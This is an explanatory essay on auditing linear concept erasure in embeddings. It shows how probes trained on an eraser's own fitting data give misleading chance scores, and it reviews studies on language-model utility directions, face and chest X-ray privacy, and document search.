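Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, derived the same expression for a closely related classifier while studying tumour data with thousands of gene measurements but only tens of patients. They state it as a bound for dimensions far larger than the sample size. Here the sample size is larger than the dimension, so the geometric argument above justifies the formula, not their theorem.

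The table gives the results for the four ways of dividing the data. "New" examples are ones that the eraser never saw.

| Arrangement | Probe's training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for everything | The 10,000 fitting examples | The same examples | 50% |
| Shared training data, separate test set | The 10,000 fitting examples | New examples | 50% |
| Eraser fitted on everything, probe cross-validated | Four fifths of the fitting sample | The remaining fifth | 29% |
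| All disjoint | 1,000 new examples | Other new examples | 53% |
| All disjoint | 10,000 new examples | Other new examples | 57% |
| All disjoint | Unlimited new examples | Other new examples | 61% |

The eraser is equally good in every row, with the same residual in the population.

The rows with disjoint data show that a probe trained on fresh data can also miss what the eraser left behind. With 1,000 training examples, the error in the probe's weights is more than ten times as large as the squared difference it is meant to detect, and its expected accuracy is 53%. On a test set of 500, chance alone often moves a score by three or four percentage points, so the analyst could easily conclude that nothing is left. An attacker with 10,000 labelled examples would do better, so an audit should train its probe on at least as many examples as an attacker could plausibly collect.

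Fan and Fan call this problem noise accumulation. Each coordinate of a class average may be accurate on its own, but the errors add up over many coordinates until a classifier can do no better than guessing, even on a problem that is perfectly solvable in principle. In an audit, a small fitting sample makes the eraser leave more of the concept behind, while a small training set makes the probe detect less of what remains. An analyst with little data may therefore have a poor eraser and a probe score that makes it look effective.

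More fitting data shrinks the residual, but slowly. The best linear probe would reach about 75% accuracy with 1,000 fitting examples and 53% with 100,000. Reducing it to 51% would take about 1.2 million examples, roughly three times the size of the biographies dataset. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, and their classes can differ in more than their averages, so these figures indicate the rough scale of the effect and don't predict the result for a particular model.

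EleutherAI's example uses 2,048 vectors in 128 dimensions, so $e$ is 0.25, close to the 0.31 of the worked example. The second logistic regression in its code learns nothing, but a fresh probe with enough data could reach about 60% accuracy if the artificial data met the assumptions and the classes were well separated before erasure.

### Why cross-validation falls below chance

Suppose the analyst fits the eraser on all 10,000 examples, then divides the erased vectors into five folds with equal numbers of women and men in each. The probe trains on four folds and is tested on the fifth. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the women's average minus the men's average in the four training folds, and $g_{\text{test}}$ the same difference in the test fold. Over the whole dataset the difference is zero, because the eraser made it so. The whole-dataset difference is also the weighted average of the two parts:

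$$\tfrac{4}{5}\, g_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{5}\, g_{\text{test}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_{\text{test}} = -4\, g_{\text{train}}$$

The classes in the test fold therefore differ in exactly the opposite direction from those in the training folds, and by four times as much. The probe uses $g_{\text{train}}$ as its weights, so the women in the test fold score lower on average than the men.

The size of the effect depends on how much the folds differ by chance. The errors in the class difference have variance $5/n$ per dimension in the training folds and $20/n$ in the test fold. The eraser forces the weighted average to zero, which leaves $g_{\text{train}}$ equal to one fifth of the difference between these errors, apart from the one deleted direction. Its variance is $\tfrac{1}{25}(5/n + 20/n) = 1/n$ per dimension, so its length is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.28. The gap in the test fold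 is four times as long, about 1.11 standard deviations, and points the wrong way. The expected accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4\sqrt{d/n}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-2\sqrt{d/n}\right) \approx 0.29$$

With $k$ folds the formula becomes $\Phi(-\sqrt{(k-1)\,d/n})$, which gives an accuracy of 39% for two folds, 29% for five and 20% for ten. With leave-one-out cross-validation, the mean-difference probe gets every example wrong. Removing a woman's biography moves the women's average slightly away from it and leaves the men's average unchanged. Since the two averages coincided before, the biography is now closer to the men's. Kohavi's majority-guessing classifier fails in the same way.

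In the simulations of Snoek and colleagues, the negative bias grew with the number of voxels, which is also consistent with the ratio $d/n$. Their remedy, refitting in every fold, would only raise the 29% in this example to 50%, the score of a same-data probe.

The true difference $D$ does not appear in the formula, so the score would be 29% whether gender had been obvious in the original vectors or someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A low cross-validated score is therefore no evidence of thorough erasure. It is not a harmless artefact either, because 29% over 10,000 predictions is far too low to be chance, and anyone who reverses the probe's answers will be right 71% of the time.

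This matters if the owner publishes the erased collection. An attacker who knows the labels of 8,000 people in it could train the probe on them, reverse its answers, and identify the gender of the other 2,000 with 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best linear probe on new examples. The attack would work even with the coin-toss labels, because the eraser used the labels to change the vectors.

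The attack gets stronger as the number of unknown labels falls. Write $x'_i$ for the erased vectors, $\bar{x}'$ for their average and $z_i$ for the labels. Equal class averages mean that

$$\sum_i z_i\,(x'_i - \bar{x}') = 0$$

This equality, which guarantees that a linear probe fails on the full collection, is a set of linear equations in the labels, one for each dimension. The eraser has deleted one of the 768 dimensions, so 767 independent equations remain. An attacker who is missing no more than 767 labels can generally solve for all of them exactly. For this to work, the owner would have to publish the vectors at high precision, and the attacker would have to know that the eraser was fitted on exactly this collection.

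## The Utility dataset: one language model, two training halves

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* is an early public report of double dipping in concept erasure, found in a real language model. Researchers in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, did the work in the summer of 2023 and posted it on LessWrong, an online forum. They mainly wanted to compare ways of finding a concept inside a model, and erasure was one of their three tests. When they trained the probe on separate data instead of the eraser's own data, they got a different answer.

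### Pairs of scenarios

The concept was utility, or how pleasant a situation is. The Utility dataset is part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Each example pairs two short scenarios and labels the more pleasant one. In one pair, the narrator forgets to wear a mask when visiting either a nursing home or a pet store, and the pet store visit is labelled as more pleasant. The labels only rank the two scenarios, so they don't show how pleasant either one is.

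The researchers put each scenario into a prompt about the amount of happiness in it, and gave the prompt to Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model that Meta released that year. The 7B model has 32 layers and 4,096-entry vectors, according to *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023). Because each label compares two scenarios, the researchers subtracted one scenario's vector from the other's and standardised the differences. The probe then had to predict from a difference vector which scenario was more pleasant.

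The dataset has about 13,700 training examples and 4,800 test examples. The researchers found their directions on the first half of the training set and kept the second half for training the probe after removal. Together with the test set, this makes a three-way split, with about 6,850 examples in each training half. They treated each layer separately and compared these methods:

| Method | How it works | Removal, with the probe trained on the second half |
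|---|---|---|
| Class means | Averages the difference vectors after turning each to point towards the more pleasant scenario | Among the best, but the probe still beat 50% |
| LEACE | Uses the formula for least-squares erasure | Among the best, but the probe still beat 50% |
| PCA on differences | Takes the direction in which the difference vectors vary most | Among the best |
| PCA on scenarios | Takes the direction in which the scenarios' own vectors vary most | Poor |
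| K-means | Sorts the scenarios' vectors into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other | Poor |
| Logistic regression | Takes the weights of a classifier trained on the differences | No visible effect |
| One prompt | Subtracts the vector for "Hate" from the vector for "Love" | No visible effect |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. The researchers also tried random directions as a baseline.

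Removing the class-means direction is the same as mean projection. Standardised differences average zero, so the two class averages lie on opposite sides of zero on a line that runs in the class-means direction. If the standardisation and the direction are computed from the same half, removing the direction makes the class averages in that half exactly equal.

### Classifying is easier than erasing

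To classify a test pair, the researchers checked whether its difference vector pointed along the direction or against it. Logistic regression was right about 83% of the time. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction, which needs no training data, was right about 78% of the time. Random directions reached about 60% after the researchers turned them to point towards higher utility. If the data were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would barely beat 50%, so a good part of the variation in these vectors probably runs along a few directions related to utility.

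The second test was steering. The researchers cut 500 scenarios short and had the model continue them while they added a direction to its vectors or subtracted it. They used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether adding the direction gave the more positive continuation. Most of the directions worked, although the one from logistic regression did much worse than the others in later layers.

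Removal is a harder test of a direction than classification, because removing a nearly correct direction can still leave much of the difference between the classes. Suppose the best linear probe is right 83% of the time, and an estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true difference between the classes, in coordinates where every direction has variance 1 within a class. Classifying with the estimated direction still gives about 80% accuracy. But projecting it out leaves 44% of the gap between the class averages, which is enough for a new probe to reach 66%.

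Logistic regression classified best but erased almost nothing. *LEACE* proves that an eraser must send the difference between the class averages to zero, and a classifier's weights usually point in another direction when the features are correlated. That is enough to explain the failed erasure. The researchers suggested that logistic regression relies on spurious correlations, which could explain why it steers poorly.

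The four points used earlier to compare LEACE with mean projection show this. One class has the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other has (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a classifier with weights (−1, 1) classifies all four points correctly. Projecting out that direction moves the class averages to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), which still differ, and a new probe can classify three of the four points correctly.

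### Chance on one half, above chance on the other

After LEACE or class-means removal, a linear probe trained on the first half, the same half used to fit the eraser, had about 50% accuracy. A probe trained on the second half scored above 50%, though the post shows these higher accuracies only in a chart. The eraser, model and concept were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the probe's training data.

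The researchers said they used separate data to make sure that removal did not just "obfuscate" the information and make it hard for a classifier to learn. A reader asked what this meant and why reusing the training set would cause it. The researchers replied that a probe trained on the fitting data scored no better than chance, while one trained on other data from the same distribution did better. They wrote that one could think of this as the removal procedure "overfitting" its training data.

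"Overfitting" seems a better word than "obfuscation" because the eraser has completely deleted the difference between the class averages in the first half, whereas "obfuscation" suggests that the difference is still there in disguised form. Some of the difference remains only in other examples, such as those in the second half.

The same reader had expected LEACE to erase much more than class means. The researchers answered that both methods have the same guarantee. The best linear probe also does equally well after either one, so LEACE's smaller edit gives it no advantage in this test.

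The researchers treated the probe's accuracy on its own training data as an upper bound on the information left after removal, and its accuracy on the test set as a lower bound. The lower bound is reasonable, apart from sampling error, but the upper bound is of little use with vectors this long. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that a linear classifier can almost always separate 6,850 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random, because there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. So unless a penalty on the weights prevents it, a probe trained on the second half can reach 100% accuracy on that half whether or not any information about utility remains.

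After erasure, a linear probe cannot perfectly separate the two classes in the first half, because the eraser has made their averages equal. A weighted sum that scored every example of one class above every example of the other would give the classes different average scores. The same kind of probe could therefore get a chance training score on the first half and a perfect one on the second, and neither score would measure how much utility information remains in new examples.

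### How much a fresh probe could find

The residual formula gives a rough idea of how far above chance a fresh probe should score. With 4,096 dimensions and a fitting half of 6,850, the squared estimation error $e = 4d/n$ is about 2.39, nearly eight times as large as in the BERT example. An accuracy of 83% before removal corresponds to class averages $D = 1.91$ standard deviations apart. The squared residual is then

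$$R^2 \approx \frac{D^2 e}{D^2 + e} = \frac{3.64 \times 2.39}{3.64 + 2.39} \approx 1.44$$

so about 40% of the squared difference survives. A mean-difference probe trained on the second half would be right about 64% of the time, and the best possible linear probe about 73%.

The 64% prediction is only a rough estimate. It assumes that the best possible accuracy before removal was 83%, but that figure came from a classifier with limited training data, so the true separation was probably larger. If the 83% had come from a mean-difference probe trained on 6,850 examples, the prediction would rise to 66%. The formula also counts all 4,096 dimensions equally, while a probe with a penalty on its weights relies mostly on the directions in which the data vary a lot. If the probe effectively used only 400 dimensions, the prediction would drop to about 56%. Any of these scores would be clearly distinguishable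 from chance on 4,800 test examples, where random variation rarely moves the accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Splitting the training data also made the eraser weaker. According to the calculation, the best linear probe would reach 68% instead of 73% if the eraser were fitted on all 13,700 training examples. The researchers used only half of the data for the eraser because they needed the other half for the probe.

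Larger models make the problem somewhat worse because their vectors are longer. Llama 2's vectors have 5,120 entries in the 13B version and 8,192 in the 70B version. With the same separation and the same 6,850 examples, the best probe after erasure would reach about 74% for the 13B version and 76% for the 70B version.

Fitting samples can be much larger when a program does the labelling. To remove part-of-speech information from language models, *LEACE* fitted its erasers on about 4.2 million automatically labelled tokens (words or pieces of words) and evaluated the models on another 4.2 million. With two equally common classes, independent tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, a fitting sample of that size would leave the best linear probe with about 51% accuracy. More information would remain in the real data, because neighbouring tokens are related and some parts of speech are rare.

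The Utility experiment tested whether a single direction captures most of what the model represents about utility. With two classes, the difference between the true averages is always a single direction, and removing it exactly would be enough to defeat every linear probe, in the sense of linear guardedness. Estimation error alone could produce the leftover accuracy of about 64%, so a probe that still works after removal doesn't show that the model represents utility along other directions.

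### What survived the stricter check

The experiment covers one model and one concept, and the post doesn't report how the result varies with the way the training set is halved. The researchers called for tests on other models and datasets, and under shifts in the data. The post also doesn't include a direct test of the overfitting explanation, which would be to fit the eraser on samples of increasing size and see whether a fresh probe's accuracy falls towards 50%.

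The comparison between methods is more informative than the leftover accuracy. Training the probe on the first half would have made the comparison unfair, since class means and LEACE get 50% there by construction and the other methods have no such guarantee. Training it on the second half removes that advantage. Class means and LEACE still removed far more than logistic regression, the one-prompt direction, K-means or PCA on scenarios. PCA on differences also did well, although it isn't required to make the class averages equal.

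*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a similar comparison on the 13B chat model with the same dataset. Class means did best overall across the classification, steering and removal tests. Logistic regression again classified best but had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Removing the "Love" minus "Hate" direction caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. K-means, which had removed little in the smaller model, had a significant effect in all three tests. The description of the removal test does not specify which examples trained the classifier after removal. If the same examples had supplied the directions, class means would automatically have scored best on that test.

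## Faces and chest radiographs: separate data for eraser and attacker

The Utility experiment covered one model and one concept. He and colleagues made the same comparison using 85 pairs of facial attributes and a set of hospital X-rays, and they report the same-data and fresh-data scores side by side.

The concern is privacy. A hospital may share embeddings of chest X-rays instead of the X-rays, so that other hospitals can build a detector for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. But the embeddings may also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which drains air from around the lung and is a sign of past invasive treatment, so the hospital erases tube status before sharing them. The attacker could be a participating hospital that looks up the tube status of its own patients, trains a classifier on their erased embeddings and applies it to other patients' embeddings. This attacker doesn't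 need the eraser or its fitting sample, so its classifier is a fresh probe.

### Five parts of the data

He and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. In each round they set one fold aside for testing and divided the people in the other four into part A (80%) and part B (20%). They then held back a tenth of each part for validation. The image counts below are calculated from these proportions and are approximate.

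| Part | Use | Face images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, training | Fits the eraser; trains and scores the same-data probe | 93,200 | 11,100 |
| A, validation | Tunes the classifiers for the permitted task | 10,400 | 1,200 |
| B, training | Trains the attackers | 23,300 | 2,800 |
| B, validation | Decides when to stop training and which attacker is better | 2,600 | 300 |
| Test fold | Scores the attackers | 32,400 | 3,800 |

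The two attackers are a logistic regression and a small neural network with two hidden layers. B needs its own validation part because choosing the better attacker on the test fold would make the attack look stronger than it is.

### Splitting by person

All images of one person stay in the same part. An example from *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* shows why. One healthy person always walks at 1 metre per second and another at 0.4, while two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program has to diagnose the disease from walking speed, with ten records per person. If the records are split at random, the program has already seen each person's speed, so it is right every time. It is right only about half the time when it has to diagnose a person it has never seen.

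Medical images identify people nearly as well. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (*Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, 2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994. Li and Oluwadare (*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, 2026) measured how much a score can change when the same patients appear in the training and test data. They split the same 3,064 brain scans either by image or by patient and trained four networks to classify tumour type. Splitting by image raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. The collection contained no exact duplicates, so the networks must have gained from different images of the same patient. Li and Oluwadare could not tell whether the networks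 recognised the patient or only shared anatomy and scanner settings.

The attacker's score can be too high or too low, depending on which parts of the data share people. If the same people appear in B and the test fold, the attacker can match the test images to people in its training data and output their labels, so its score is too high. If the same people appear in A and the test fold, the eraser is partly fitted to the test images, so the score is too low. When both overlaps occur, the errors could offset each other and produce a believable score.

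Splitting by person doesn't stop researchers from adjusting their methods after looking at the test results. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* calls this implicit reuse of test data the most important remaining problem and recommends isolating the test data from the beginning. He and colleagues did this for the faces, which came from CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. They explored and formed their hypotheses on 2,035 people and set aside the other 8,142, with 161,840 images, until the main experiment. They did not set aside any X-rays and had already used them in exploratory runs, so the X-ray test of their hypotheses was less independent.

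### Three scores for the same faces

CelebA labels every photograph with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling, eyeglasses or sideburns. In each of the 85 pairs, one attribute stands in for the permitted task and the other for the sensitive attribute that LEACE should remove. None of these attributes is really secret, but the pairs range from unrelated to strongly associated. Each of four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) turned every photograph into 768 numbers. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest of the four models' averages.

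| Probe | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A | A | 0.5 |
| Linear | B | Test fold | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | B | Test fold | 0.863–0.903 |

The same-data probe scored exactly 0.5 in all 1,700 audits, across every pair, fold and model. Using fresh data with a linear probe raised the score only slightly. Replacing the linear probe with a network, still on fresh data, raised it a great deal.

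### Does estimation error explain the linear score?

With balanced classes, 768 dimensions and 93,200 fitting images, the squared residual $R^2 \approx 4d/n$ is 0.033. AUROC depends on the difference between two people's scores, which has twice the variance of a single score, so the earlier accuracy formula for a mean-difference probe becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt{2\,(R^2 + 4d/m)}}\right)$$

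This gives 0.52 with the 23,300 training images in B and 0.55 with unlimited training images. The latter is the rough upper reference that He and colleagues derive for balanced classes. The measured scores are above 0.52 and suspiciously close to 0.55.

Class imbalance explains part of the gap because it increases both the residual and the probe's error. *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2017) lists the imbalance of all 40 attributes. Smiling is nearly balanced, but only about one image in 18 shows sideburns. Averaged over the attributes that LEACE removed, these ratios raise the prediction for the available training data to about 0.53 and the upper reference to about 0.57.

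The formula also treats all images as independent, but CelebA has about 20 of each person, so the 93,200 fitting images show only about 4,700 people. If all images of a person were identical, the effective sample size would be the number of people, and the prediction for balanced classes would rise from 0.52 to 0.60. The true value should lie between these two. After allowing for class imbalance, the measured scores are consistent with an effective sample size 1.5 to 3 times smaller than the number of images, which seems plausible with about 20 photographs of each person.

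The effect should vary with the attribute. A person's sex is the same in all their photographs, so the peculiarities of their face always count towards the same class average. Most people smile in some photographs and not in others, so their peculiarities enter both averages and partly cancel. For brain recordings, *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* similarly found that having the same people in training and test data inflated scores more for Alzheimer's disease, where each person has a single label, than for seizures, which come and go.

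So estimation error can account for the linear scores on the faces, although nobody has measured how similar the embeddings of one person are. It cannot account for a network's score of 0.863 or more, which is far above the upper reference for what the residual difference could reveal. Most of the information must lie in patterns that LEACE is not designed to remove.

### Chest tubes

The X-rays come from CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Experts marked the chest tubes directly on the images, so the labels don't depend on written reports. A tube is visible in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of these also show a pneumothorax. He et al. mainly used RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and repeated the analysis with DINOv2 and with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The documented training data of these models do not include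 CANDID-PTX, which rules out one more kind of overlap.

Estimation error should matter much more for the radiographs than for the faces. Only about 820 of the fitting images show a tube, and the formula gives a squared residual of about 1.0, thirty times the value for a balanced attribute in CelebA. A linear probe with unlimited fresh data could reach an AUROC of about 0.76, and one trained on the 2,800 images in B could reach about 0.62.

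The same-data probe again scored exactly 0.5 in every fold and for every model. On the RAD-DINO embeddings, the better of the two fresh attackers reached 0.804 after LEACE, compared with 0.934 before it.

This score is hard to interpret, because most people with a chest tube have a collapsed lung. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess that every patient with a pneumothorax has a tube. This guess needs no embedding and has an AUROC of

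$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.88 - 0.11}{2} \approx 0.886$$

where 0.88 is the share of images with a tube that show a pneumothorax, and 0.11 is the share among images without a tube. The attack's 0.804 is lower. A hospital that had agreed to share the diagnosis might therefore conclude that the embeddings disclose nothing further.

To test that conclusion, He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only patients with the same diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis then gives no advantage, so a score above 0.5 means that the embedding reveals something more. The attacker scored 0.771. This was well above the noise, since 97.5% of the scores stayed below 0.578 when the researchers shuffled the tube labels in its training data. However, each test fold has only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, so the result rests on few examples of that kind.

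### Equal averages can hide a difference within each diagnosis

Suppose 80% of the patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without a tube. A linear score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It contains no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, but it averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the others. Linear guardedness forbids this difference. If the score is still to separate the two diagnoses by one point in both groups, patients with a tube must score 0.6 lower than other patients with the same diagnosis:

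| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| No tube | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The overall averages now match, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can still tell tube status from the score. He and colleagues prove that when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, any eraser that equalizes the overall averages and keeps any linear information about the diagnosis must leave a difference in averages within at least one diagnosis group. The result holds for the whole population, so a larger fitting sample can't prevent this difference.

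Confound regression subtracts the estimated difference directly from the patients with a tube, which can make things worse. In the table, this subtraction created a difference within each diagnosis where there had been none. When He and colleagues tried the method on BiomedCLIP embeddings, the network's AUROC within diagnosis groups rose from 0.803 to 0.946 after the correction. It also rose for the other two models.

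They propose a variant of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis group and preserves the difference between diagnoses. On RAD-DINO embeddings, this task-conditional LEACE gave about the same protection as standard LEACE (0.767 compared with 0.771) and did far less damage to the permitted task. A linear pneumothorax detector had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant. On CelebA, where most pairs are only weakly associated, the reduction in damage was not significant across all pairs after correction for multiple tests.

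### How much comes from each cause

Estimation error, information visible only to nonlinear classifiers, and differences within diagnosis groups can each let a fresh attacker succeed after LEACE. After the main experiment, He and colleagues added an analysis that helps to separate these causes. They fitted the eraser on part A and the test fold together, as an owner with a fixed collection to release might do, and still trained the attackers on part B. The attackers can learn the eraser's estimation error from part B, but on average that error does not appear in the test images, because the eraser was fitted on them too. Any remaining leakage must therefore have another cause.

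The logistic regression's scores show this most clearly. The table gives its AUROC on RAD-DINO embeddings within each diagnosis group.

| Eraser and fitting sample | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, fitted on other patients | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| LEACE, fitted on the released embeddings | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| Task-conditional LEACE, fitted on other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| Task-conditional LEACE, fitted on the released embeddings | 0.502 | 0.483 |

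Fitting LEACE on the released embeddings removed 41% of the attacker's advantage over chance in one group and 71% in the other. The remaining advantage comes from the difference within diagnosis groups, which LEACE does not remove. The task-conditional version removed that too.

The fall from 0.651 to 0.502 is the purest case of estimation error in the experiment. The task-conditional eraser has to estimate a separate direction for patients without a pneumothorax, and its fitting sample contains only about 100 images of such patients with a tube. By the residual formula, the squared error of that estimate is about 8, which is probably larger than the squared difference being estimated. The eraser therefore mostly missed the intended direction on new patients.

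For the neural network, estimation error matters much less. These are its scores within diagnosis groups, combined over both groups:

| Eraser and fitting sample | RAD-DINO | DINOv2 | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, fitted on other patients | 0.771 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| LEACE, fitted on the released embeddings | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.721 |
| Task-conditional LEACE, fitted on the released embeddings | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.662 |

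Removing estimation error took away 4% to 12% of the network's advantage over chance, depending on the model. Making the averages equal within diagnosis groups took away another 17% to 31%. The remaining 57% to 72% must be nonlinear, since the group averages no longer differ in the released embeddings. These shares are rough, because AUROC is not additive and removing the causes in another order could change them.

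Nonlinear information therefore accounts for most of the leakage in both datasets. On the faces, the fresh linear probe's advantage over chance is about a tenth to a seventh of the network's. Correcting the double dipping but keeping a linear probe would have raised the reported AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.55 and still missed most of the leakage.

Each cause also needs its own remedy. More fitting data reduces estimation error, and fitting the eraser within diagnosis groups addresses the linear differences there. Using separate data for the attacker lets researchers measure all three kinds of leakage on new people, but it doesn't remove any of them.

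Nonlinear information is the hardest to remove without making the embeddings less useful. *TEMPER* (2026) describes a test of LEACE on face-recognition embeddings in which the group averages on the training data agreed to 13 decimal places. On another collection of faces, a linear attacker recovered gender 48% of the time, about chance, while a neural network recovered it 96% of the time. Keeping only 22 of the 512 dimensions before applying LEACE reduced the network's success to 55.5% but also made face recognition worse. With the threshold set to accept one in a thousand pairs of different people, the system accepted 80.9% of genuine matches, down from 97.6%.

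## Document embeddings: when the fitted data are the data in use

A hospital that shares X-ray embeddings needs an eraser that works on patients outside its fitting sample. But someone who studies one fixed collection of documents may never apply the eraser to anything else. The fitting sample is then the whole population of interest, and equal class averages on that sample may be the guarantee they want.

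### Searching a mixed collection

Document search turns every text into a vector and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Clustering by topic also relies on distances between vectors. Both can go wrong when a collection mixes sources or languages, because the vectors record these as well as the subject matter. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, give the example of a political scientist who pools senators' tweets with summaries of congressional bills. Some clusters then consist mostly of tweets and others mostly of bill summaries. To correct this, they use LEACE to erase the source from the vectors, or the language if the collection is multilingual.

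They fitted each eraser on a pooled collection, then applied and evaluated it on the same vectors. One collection held summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions in German and Italian. To imitate a partly matched archive, they kept both versions of 1,024 decisions and only one version, chosen at random, of another 1,760. They fitted the eraser on all 3,808 summaries, then used each of the 2,048 matched summaries as a query and counted how often its translation ranked first. With the multilingual model E5-large, the translation ranked first for 17.5% of queries before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. They also grouped bills and newspaper articles into 21 clusters. After erasure, the share of documents that belonged to their cluster's most common topic rose for all ten models, in one case from 38% to 55%.

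These gains are not circular in the way a same-data probe's score is. Fitting the eraser used the language labels but no information about which summaries were translations of each other, so it did not guarantee better search.

Fan and colleagues also claim that the eraser removes all linear correlation with the source or language. In a plot of the German and French summaries, two separate clouds merge after erasure, which they take to indicate that a linear classifier can no longer separate the languages. They plot the same vectors they used to fit the eraser. The claim holds for that collection, at least for the convex losses that linear guardedness covers, but the plot is not evidence about summaries added later.

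They did apply frozen erasers to other benchmarks, and search there got no worse. This tested for accidental damage. It did not test whether an eraser fitted on bills and newspapers hides the source of new bills and newspapers.

### The same eraser on documents it never saw

That measurement comes from a later study, *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026). Two of its four authors had also worked on the earlier paper. The study mainly tests whether an eraser can work without labels, for instance by clustering the vectors and treating the clusters as labels. It uses LEACE with the true labels as a reference.

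For most collections, they fitted every component of the eraser on a training half of the documents and froze it. They trained and tested probes by five-fold cross-validation within the held-out half, keeping translations of the same text in the same fold. Because the eraser was fitted on other documents, the fit does not bias the probe's score below chance.

The table shows the held-out AUROC for a small multilingual model with 384-entry vectors. With three classes, this is the average of the AUROCs for telling each class from the other two.

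| Collection | Erased attribute | Either probe, before erasure | Linear probe after LEACE | Neural network after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries | Language | 0.999 | 0.577 | 0.923 |
| Articles of Swiss federal law | Language | 1.000 | 0.644 | 0.958 |
| US Supreme Court case summaries | Source | 0.999 | 0.615 | 0.880 |

On the other collections, the linear probe scored 0.609 for bills and tweets, 0.649 for news articles in four languages and 0.658 for policy documents from three sources.

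Kiepura and colleagues also checked the covariance between vectors and labels in the training part. In 55 fits, LEACE cut it to at most about four millionths of its original size. When they repeated one fit per collection at higher numerical precision, the remainder fell to a few parts in 10<sup>15</sup>, which shows that it was rounding error. This check confirms that the software applies the formula correctly, which is all that a linear same-data probe could confirm. People are unlikely to mistake it for evidence about new documents. They write that because LEACE guarantees erasure only for the statistics it was fitted on, "its held-out AUC need not reach chance".

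The estimation-error formula used for the face images predicts the linear scores fairly well. For bills and tweets, it predicts 0.60, and the measured score was 0.609. For pairs of court-summary sources, it predicts 0.66 to 0.68, and the measured scores were 0.622 to 0.648. For pairs of Swiss languages, it predicts 0.64, and the measured scores were 0.576 to 0.600.

The order of these gaps suggests that they depend on how many documents have a counterpart in the other class. Every Swiss decision appears in each language, so its subject matter enters both class averages and cancels when the eraser subtracts one from the other. That leaves less error in the estimated direction than the formula assumes. About half of the court summaries have a counterpart in the other source, and none of the tweets has a matching bill. The opposite happens when the erased concept is a celebrity's sex, because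 all the photographs of one person count towards the same average.

The articles of federal law don't fit this pattern as well. They match the court summaries in number and languages, and each article appears in all three languages, yet the linear probe scored higher on them than on the summaries. This is possibly because the researchers split this collection by whole law. The eraser never saw the laws in the held-out half, but the probe could train on some articles of a law and be tested on others. Somebody who has labelled documents closely related to the target may similarly recover more of the erased concept than the average figure suggests.

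### Good search with plenty of leakage

The improvement in search carried over to held-out documents. In the German–Italian collection, the small multilingual model placed the right translation in the top ten for 19.0% of held-out queries before erasure and 95.7% afterwards. Fan and colleagues had measured a rise from 9.3% to 93.0% on the documents used to fit their eraser, with a model of the same family and size. The two collections differ in composition, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gain clearly didn't come from reusing the fitting data.

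Search can work this well even when a probe still detects language, because search compares only two documents at a time. The remaining difference between the class averages is small compared with the other differences between two court decisions, so it rarely changes which one is closest. A probe learns from thousands of labelled documents and can detect a difference too small to affect any single comparison. Nonlinear traces of language also seem to do little harm to search. For German and French, a network could still tell the languages apart after LEACE with an AUROC of 0.961, but search placed the right translation in the top ten 96.4% of the time.

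Less leakage can come with worse search results. For one of their label-free methods, Kiepura and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a mixture of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and used 32 of these directions to fit the eraser. On the three-language court summaries, the network probe's AUROC was 0.838 with this eraser, compared with 0.923 with labelled LEACE, but the top-ten rate was also lower, at 91.6% compared with 96.9%. Labelled LEACE is therefore the better choice of the two for a linguist who only wants to find translations, even though it leaks more.

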